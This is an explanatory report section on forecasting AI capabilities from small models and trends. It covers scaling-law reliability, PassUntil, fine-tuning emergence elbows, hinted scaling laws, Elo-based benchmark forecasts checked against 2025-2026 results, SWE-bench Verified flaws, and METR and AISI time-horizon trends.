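### How often the second link holds

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often loss and task score are predictably linked. They re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that such links were reliable on average. Scores closely followed a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%), after a standard transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

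Small changes in the setup could also change the trend. Two research teams trained models on the same web text, C4, and tested them on CommonsenseQA. The teams' models differed in some design details, and one team offered fewer answer choices. That team's scores didn't move steadily in one direction as loss fell, while the other team's followed a clean curve.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss matters. When researchers compared models with the same loss on text from the C4 dataset, those trained on the RedPajama dataset did better than those trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they compared models with the same loss on computer code, those trained on C4 did better.

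The 39% describes one set of tasks and models and is not an estimate of how often forecasts succeed. Some of the irregular cases may come from testing too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one team's models but did show one in the other team's, which covered a wider range. The better results of Krajewski and colleagues come from 12 popular benchmarks and exclude runs near chance, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a forecaster should first check for a stable trend with the particular task, training data and test format.

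Another response is to stop assuming any particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and the model's losses on individual tokens, rather than their average. The network's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. However, past scores that are all at chance give the network little to extrapolate from.

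### Tuning the small models

Even the first link can fail if the small models are badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main cause of failure is poor tuning of the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted a loss curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no curve was visible. With 16 they couldn't estimate it reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

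Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would find a good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. Poor tuning makes the small models look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the curve. The extra tuning takes relatively little compute, since a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

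Good tuning does not make long extrapolations safe. The curves worked well for models about ten times larger, but beyond that small sampling errors grew. The cause is the constant c, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, which small models barely reveal. As an invented example, let x be compute relative to the smallest model, and compare two curves:

loss = 1 + 2 × x^(−0.10)

loss = 2 + x^(−0.23)

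Between x = 1 and x = 10, the two predicted losses differ by at most 0.02 nats. At x = 10,000, the first is 1.80 and the second is 2.12.

Lourie and colleagues recommend using small experiments mainly to compare model designs. They argue that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, so a design that reaches a given loss with less compute is better, even if nobody can predict those abilities. This no longer holds when the data changes, and they conclude that small experiments then have limited power to predict results at large scale.

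### Detecting success rates close to zero

The methods above work only once scores have started to rise. When every available model scores zero, a forecaster can still look for success rates too small for an ordinary test to show.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure very low success rates with a method called PassUntil. The model keeps answering the same question until it has given r correct answers, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, two correct answers in 40,000 attempts give an estimate of one in 20,000. They stop at around 100,000 attempts if the model still hasn't succeeded.

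They then extrapolate the success rate to larger models by multiplying token probabilities, as in the earlier explanation of sudden jumps in arithmetic. For a model with N parameters, this gives

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

The researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. They made two forecasts, one from a single curve for the whole test and one from a separate curve for each question. Where the small models had too few successes on a question, the second forecast also used their loss on the correct answer. The table gives the results for models trained on code alone and for models trained on a mixture of code and general text.

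| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the second forecast was off by only 0.05% of the actual value. The same method was 19% too high on Emoji Movie, where the model guesses a film from a row of emoji. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, but the target model's success rate of 0.26% was still far below the point where an ordinary test would show a jump. The experiment therefore shows that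 tiny success rates grow smoothly, but doesn't show that they predict the jump.

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing produces far more correct answers than a slight improvement in ability does. It is also expensive for agents. Song and colleagues reported a cost of $1.19 per item for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and at that rate 100,000 attempts at one problem would cost $119,000.

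### What several steps do to the curve

Hu and colleagues also prove that if every step of a composite task follows their formula and the steps' success rates multiply, the success rate of the whole task does not follow the formula. Progress on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because fast-improving steps drive the early gains and the slowest step limits the later ones.

In an invented example, step A improves quickly with model size (c = 4, α = 1), while step B improves slowly (c = 1, α = 0.2).

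| Relative model size | Step A | Step B | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 67% | 53% | 36% |
| 100 | 96% | 67% | 65% |

A forecaster who fits the formula to the first two results for the whole task will predict 81% for the largest model, which is 16 points too high. Extrapolating each step separately and multiplying the forecasts gives the correct 65%. Component scores can therefore improve forecasts for larger models even when smaller models already have measurable scores on the whole task, provided the steps are close to independent.

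Success can also grow faster than the formula predicts, as it did on five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts, so the researchers couldn't classify the curve. They suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A formula with two such mechanisms fitted the curves more closely, but it has more adjustable numbers, and the researchers call their test superficial. If the idea is right, forecasts from small models will be too low for such tasks.

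### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models that score at chance, training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appears in weaker models than it would without fine-tuning, and using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They use this trend to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability with few-shot prompting, meaning with only a few examples in its prompt.

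They describe performance with a line that is flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at chance, B, until the loss falls to E, then rises in a straight line with slope A as the loss falls further. For example, if E is 1.9 nats, B is 25% and A is 150 points per nat, models score 25% at a loss of 2.0 and 40% at a loss of 1.8.

The emergence law gives the position of the elbow for a number of fine-tuning examples D:

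E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

With invented values of k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.80, and natural logarithms, the elbow falls at a loss of 2.28 with 1,000 examples, 2.01 with 100 and 1.83 with 5. If the best small model has a loss of 1.9, the forecaster can observe the first two elbows but must extrapolate to the third.

Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the following procedure for each task.

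1. Take six to nine checkpoints from the training of the 3-billion-parameter model, all with scores close to chance.
2. Fine-tune each one separately on the full set of examples and on random subsets, the smallest often containing a few hundred examples.
3. Fit A, B, k, α and C to all the results together, giving more weight to the smaller subsets.
4. Set D to the number of examples in the prompt, usually five to seven, and calculate E.
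5. Compare this with the elbow in the few-shot scores of all three model sizes.

Fine-tuning seems necessary to move the elbow. Neither increasing the number of examples in the prompt from zero to five nor training a short block of numbers placed before the input moved it much. But even a very limited change to the model's own parameters moved it about as far as full fine-tuning.

The table gives the results for MMLU and CommonsenseQA, both described earlier, and for GSM8K and CoLA. In CoLA, a model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The last column shows how far ahead the method worked, measured as the compute of the first model past the elbow divided by the compute of the most advanced checkpoint needed for a successful forecast.

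| Task | Predicted elbow, nats | 90% interval | Actual elbow, nats | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the actual elbow, which was the criterion for success. That margin is fairly generous, since 0.1 nats can correspond to a model 2.6 times as large. Llama 2's training loss, for example, was about 1.675 nats with 13 billion parameters and 1.575 with 34 billion. The 90% intervals did less well, missing the actual elbow on MMLU and CoLA. If the intervals were accurate and the tasks independent, two or more misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time. On CoLA the ability also appeared in weaker models than predicted,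 which is a more serious error for an early warning than predicting the ability too soon.

The leads depend on a handful of checkpoints. When Snell and colleagues removed the most advanced checkpoint from the fit, the error was only 0.026 nats on CoLA but rose to 0.985 on CommonsenseQA. This supports the longer lead for CoLA. The figure for GSM8K is less certain because it relies on a forecast that succeeded with four checkpoints removed, even though the forecast with three removed narrowly failed.

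The choice of fine-tuning examples also mattered. The researchers drew two random subsets of each size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 nats using only one set of subsets and 0.035 using only the other. A forecaster with only one set could not have known which error to expect.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models already existed, so this was a test on known results. The researchers also compared different versions of the emergence law on the same four tasks. Their only forecast beyond existing models was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16% of them. Using fine-tuned versions of these models, Snell and colleagues predicted that a larger Llama 2 would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. A different method of estimating the uncertainty gave a range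 from 225 to 830 billion.

Nobody has tested this forecast, because Meta didn't release a Llama 2 model above 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion, which is within the range, but Meta trained it on a different and much larger dataset. A test would need a larger model trained like Llama 2 on the same data.

Snell and colleagues doubt that the method will work as well for agents, which may have to combine many skills. They point out that fine-tuning on a limited amount of varied data often fails to improve a model's general abilities. If a task needs planning, tool use and recovery from errors, a few hundred examples might teach a small model the format of the task and one of these skills, but the model would still fail the whole task and the forecaster would have no elbow to extrapolate from. Even APPS, the hardest of the tests, requires writing only one program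 at a time.

### Giving small models hints

A newer method leaves the models unchanged and makes the task easier. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a model part of a correct solution and measure how its accuracy rises with the size of the hint. They tried three kinds of hint:

- the first part of a written solution
- the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden
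- help from a stronger model, whose preferences for the next token they add to those of the model they are testing

Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level H, even for models that score close to zero without help. A hint also has much the same effect as extra compute. Suppose raising H by 0.4 improves accuracy as much as ten times the compute. A small model with H = 0.8 then shows roughly what a model with a hundred times the compute would do unaided. The researchers fit one formula to all the hint levels and model sizes together:

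accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b) × σ(β₁ × log₁₀(C) + β₂ × H + β₃))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a and b are its upper and lower limits after rescaling, and F is a floor for models that have not begun to improve. To forecast a larger model's performance, they enter its compute and set H to zero.

They tested this on Delphi, a series of models trained with steadily increasing compute. The largest used 10²³ operations and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The formula predicted this score to within 3 points using models trained with at most a thousandth of that compute and given hints from a stronger model. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the largest model's compute. Across GSM8K and two much harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

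This lead is much longer than the fourfold one from fine-tuning, though the studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues predicted where improvement begins, while van Adrichem and colleagues predicted a final score. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested their predictions on existing models, and their main comparison includes only pairs of models and tests where some models scored zero and others didn't.

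The method needs written solutions or a stronger model. If a stronger model can already do the task, it is too late to forecast when the ability will first appear, although a forecast may still help a developer that is behind. People can write solutions to tasks that no model can do, but a long agent task often has many good solutions, and a hint based on one of them might not help an agent that has started on another. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest trying the method on such tasks, but so far the evidence comes from questions with short final answers.

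### Chance and warning signs within a training run

Models trained with the same recipe can gain an ability at different times, but a forecast based on compute or loss gives one threshold for the whole family. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten Pythia models at each size that differed only in their random starting conditions. The ability to continue a repeated sequence, a simple task, appeared at different points in training, and some of the smallest models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average. A forecaster who has trained only one small model at each size could mistake this random variation for an effect of size.

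*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when an ability will appear in each training run. It uses induction, a similar ability in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it has to develop an internal component that takes information from the previous token. In 30 small models with the same configuration, when this component formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with when induction appeared. The median lead time was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training.

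Across 80 runs with different settings, induction appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the component took to form. The researchers fixed this rule before testing it on a new configuration, and all five outcomes fell within the predicted intervals.

Here researchers successfully forecast a composite ability from one of its components, and they recorded the prediction in advance. This worked because they already knew which component induction depends on. Nobody has identified a comparable component for an ability such as recovering from a failed step in a long task.

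## Dating a forecast and scoring it against what happened

Extrapolating from small models can show how much training compute an ability will need. To predict when someone will build a model with that ability, a forecaster also has to predict how fast the best models will improve. Pimpale and colleagues did this in early 2025 for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 cybersecurity challenges from professional-level competitions) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research). Their forecasts were for January 2026, so we can now compare them with the results.

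### From a rating to a date

Pimpale and colleagues measured general capability with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. People compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. If the models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that model A wins a vote is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes.

The forecast has two links. The first is the trend in the best rating over time. The second is a curve, fitted to existing agents, that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In an invented example, the best model is rated 1,300 today, the best rating rises by 10 points a month, and the curve is

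score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − 1,330)/60))

The best agent scores 38% today. In 12 months the best agent's rating should be 1,420, which corresponds to a score of 82%. The same curve gives a date for any chosen score. An agent needs a rating of about 1,462 to score 90%, and the best agent should get there in about 16 months. A forecaster who isn't sure of the monthly rise can use a range of values to get a range of scores and dates.

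| Monthly rise in the best rating | Score after 12 months | Months until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 75% | 20.2 |
| 10 points | 82% | 16.2 |
| 12 points | 87% | 13.5 |

The forecast's error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means progress was faster than expected. If the forecast is 82% and the best agent scores 70% after 12 months, the error is −12 points and the outcome falls below the forecast range of 75–87%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 32 points, so the method's error is still more than 60% smaller.

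The predicted date needs to be evaluated separately from the predicted score. If an agent first reaches 90% after 19 months, the central forecast was about three months too early, but the actual date was within the forecast range. If no agent has reached 90% after 21 months, the range was wrong, though the size of the error isn't known yet. Near the top of the curve, a small error in the predicted score also produces a large error in the predicted date. In the example, the score takes about four months to rise from 82% to 90% and about ten more to reach 98%.

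### Six routes and a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast a model's benchmark score. Each uses the model's training compute or its release date to predict the score, either directly or by first predicting the model's Elo rating or its first principal component (the main summary of its results on many benchmarks). Predicting the score directly from release date is an ordinary time trend, so the comparison included a simple baseline.

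In a backtest on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the route from date to principal component to benchmark had an error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the route from date to Elo to benchmark.

They used the Elo route for agents even though its error was slightly larger. To calculate a principal component, a forecaster needs every model's scores on the same benchmarks, and the leaderboard covered only open models. Many of the best agents used closed models, which did have Elo ratings. The backtest supports the agent forecasts only indirectly, because the leaderboard tests models on questions and short tasks. It didn't check how well a rating predicts success at repairing software or breaking into a system.

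Neither route strictly predicts a composite task from its component skills. An Elo rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers, not whether the model can find a bug, plan a repair or recover from a failed command. The principal component is a little closer because it comes from tests of separate abilities, but it reduces them to one number. In both cases, the forecaster uses results from agents that have already attempted the composite task to estimate how general capability relates to it. The method is therefore a forecast from general capability and time, and its record provides little evidence about whether component scores would improve the forecast.

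### The forecasts for January 2026

The table compares the forecasts with the best published results for models released by the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, the code that the agent starts with scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1.

| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | −6.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 80.9% | +26.9 points |
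| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| Cybench, low | 55% | 82% | +27 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.04 | +0.31 |

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the SWE-bench result, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The low forecast assumed a simple set of tools, so this result isn't a fair test of it. But for that forecast to be right, the model would have had to score 27 points lower with simpler tools.

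Anthropic reported that the same model had an average success rate of 82% per attempt on 39 of Cybench's 40 challenges. If the model had failed the missing challenge every time, its score would still have been 80%, so the omission hardly matters. Elicitation is harder to compare, because Anthropic gave the model a code editor, a terminal and standard security tools, which may be closer to the low-elicitation condition than to a system tuned for this benchmark. If so, 27 points is a fairer measure of the forecast's error than 16.

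The RE-Bench result comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which gives 1.04 for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test. Google left out two of the seven problems because they require internet access. It gave the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five and kept the best score on four of them. It used the average on the fifth because that problem hides the score from the agent, so the agent couldn't have known which attempt to submit.

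The forecast would be wrong whatever Gemini 3 Pro had scored on the two missing problems. Its scores on the other five average 1.04 and add up to 5.2, so even with zeros on the missing two, its average over all seven would have been 0.74. The missing problems do affect whether the model reached expert level, because it would have needed about 0.9 on each of them to average 1 over the full set.

The predicted dates show the same pattern as the scores. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach 90% on Cybench, and agents got there before the start of the 95% interval. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 challenges, so the score on the full set could have been as low as 86%. On RE-Bench, the forecast of 0.73 for January 2026 implies that agents would reach expert level (a score of 1) after that month, but Gemini 3 Pro had already passed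 1 on five problems by November 2025.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was too high. It predicted 87% for January, which implies 90% soon afterwards, but the highest single-attempt score in Google DeepMind's February comparison of leading models was 80.8%.

### Flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified

The smallest error in the table is the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Some tests required details missing from the problem description. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails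 if it uses another name.

If those 82 problems were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The forecast of 87% could not have come true, and Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% would mean it had solved about 97% of the sound problems.

Models still solve some of the flawed tasks, apparently because they have seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions from memory. Flawed tests therefore lower the score and memorisation raises it, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

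The forecast was about the benchmark score, so its error is still −6.1 points. But the audit makes that small error weaker evidence about how well software skill can be forecast, because a true skill level well above or below 80.9% could have produced the same score.

Even the task set varies between evaluators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses 484 of the 500 problems in *SWE-bench Verified* and labels the benchmark as flawed. It also significantly upgraded its agent software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

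### Simple rivals and human forecasters

The obvious alternative is to extend a straight line through recent scores, but the resulting forecast depends heavily on which scores are used. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024. Extending that rate of 7 points a month for another year gives an impossible 146%. By early May 2025 the best score was 70%. A straight line from the end of December through that score reaches about 85% at the end of 2025, and an S-shaped curve through the same two scores reaches about 82%. Both are closer to the outcome than the 87% forecast, but they use several months of results that Pimpale and colleagues didn't have.

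Human forecasters are a fairer comparison because they predicted nearly the same outcomes at about the same time. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The table also includes a forecast that assumes no change from the best scores known around the start of 2025: 62% on SWE-bench Verified, 45% on Cybench and 0.61 on RE-Bench.

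| Benchmark | Error of Elo route, high elicitation where available | Error of survey median | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −6 points | −7 points | +19 points |
| Cybench | +16 points | +20 points | +37 points |
| RE-Bench | +0.31 | −0.06 | +0.43 |

The Elo route was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all three benchmarks, although on RE-Bench its error was only about a quarter smaller. It did slightly better than the survey on the other two benchmarks but much worse on RE-Bench, where the survey's median forecast was 1.1. Epoch AI used a different RE-Bench result, 1.13, also for Gemini 3 Pro on five problems, and the survey's forecast would be even closer to that figure.

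The survey's Cybench forecasts started from an outdated score. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, so they told respondents that the best score was 35%. Adding those 10 points to the median forecast of 62% gives 72%, which is still 10 points too low. Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and suggests that the forecasts were also low because respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

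Respondents could also give 80% intervals, which contained the outcome 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench and 70% of the time for Cybench. These shares are close to 80%, but they are limited evidence of good calibration because everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes. A single surprising result could fall outside most of the intervals on a question.

The timing of the responses also mattered. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards.

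### Time horizons and their revisions

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, but an evaluator can in principle always add longer tasks. This is one reason to forecast time horizons instead. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time d. A one-hour horizon grows to 8 hours in two years if d is 8 months, and to 34 hours if d is 4.7 months.

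Both of those doubling times are AISI estimates for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months, the pace its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives for some areas. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

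The February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check covers only past models, so it can't detect a later change of pace, and the next two models fell far from the fitted line.

Nobody can say exactly how far, because the tests are too short. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. When a model almost never fails, the data set a lower limit on its horizon but barely constrain the upper limit. AISI could calculate horizons only because it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

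METR's software trend also turned out to be too slow. METR originally estimated that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the trend implies about 2.4 hours by November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes for that model on the original tasks, about twice as long.

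METR had noted at the time that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this was speculative because it relied on only six data points. It would still have been the better forecast, since it implies a time horizon of between 3.4 and 7.9 hours for November 2025. The estimate from the longer history was steadier, but progress no longer followed that pace.

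In January 2026 METR revised its measurements by adding longer tasks, removing some flawed ones and changing the software that runs the tests. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. Estimated yearly growth went from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold without any new model. A forecaster who compares an old projection with a new measurement should check whether the tasks are the same, because if they differ, part of the apparent error may come from the revision.

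Even the revised figures are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 is still 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the original tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they provided little information about a model with a much longer horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR doesn't measure every new model, so the longest measured horizon can be shorter than that of the best existing model.

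The choice of trend matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. From 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 17 hours a year later, and a 131-day doubling time gives about 37. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher notes that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher made forecasts for 2026 in January and a month later considered the ones for software engineering much too conservative.

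AISI calculated from METR's results that software horizons at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Mythos Preview is included. This is close to AISI's own figure for cyber tasks. The agreement is reassuring about the general pace, but the two estimates aren't independent, because cyber and software skills overlap and both estimates use many of the same models.

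### Tracing the errors

A two-step forecast can go wrong at either step. To find out which, the forecaster can put the best model's actual rating into the original curve. In the invented example, the agent scored 70% instead of the predicted 82%. If the best rating was 1,380 instead of 1,420, the curve gives 70%, so the whole error came from predicting the rating. If the rating was 1,420 as predicted, the curve was wrong. Without this calculation for the real forecasts, we can only judge the possible causes from the direction of the errors and how evaluators ran the tests.

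New training methods are the most likely reason progress on Cybench and RE-Bench was faster than predicted. Apollo Research, where Pimpale and colleagues made the forecasts, warned on publication that they didn't account for recent gains from using more computing power while a model works on a task. Some of the researchers therefore thought the forecasts were too conservative. Reasoning models use that extra computing power much better because of how developers train them, so the effects of training and computing power are hard to separate. If the new training improved agents' work more than the answers people vote on, a curve fitted to earlier models would also have been too low.

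Larger budgets during the tests explain less than one might expect. AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated the faster cyber trend, so a rising token budget can't have caused the acceleration. On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts per problem, the same as OpenAI's o1-preview had when it scored 0.60 in 2024, though Gemini may have used more tokens in each attempt. Budgets still matter for forecasts of what models can do in use, where no such limits apply.

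*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster trend to rapid growth in the computing power companies spend on reinforcement learning. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of total spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. A forecaster who accepts this argument should not extend the recent doubling time indefinitely. AISI's cyber results had not shown a slowdown as of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both came out above the faster trend.

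Saturation probably explains part of the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its audit, and flawed problems are a plausible reason for the slowdown. Before the audit, Epoch AI doubted that flaws had capped scores near 80%. Other analyses had put the share of faulty problems at 5–10%, and in Epoch AI's own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But that figure combines many models' successes, some of which may have relied on memorised answers. Cybench had room for a much larger rise in 2025, but Anthropic considered it saturated too after Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93.

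None of this explains why the Elo route missed so badly on RE-Bench when the survey's median was almost right. Respondents who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would optimise heavily for this kind of work, that reasoning models suited it, and that its fast feedback would help, and an Elo rating doesn't include this information. But the survey's success could also be luck, since the same group was 20 points too low on Cybench, where similar arguments would have applied.
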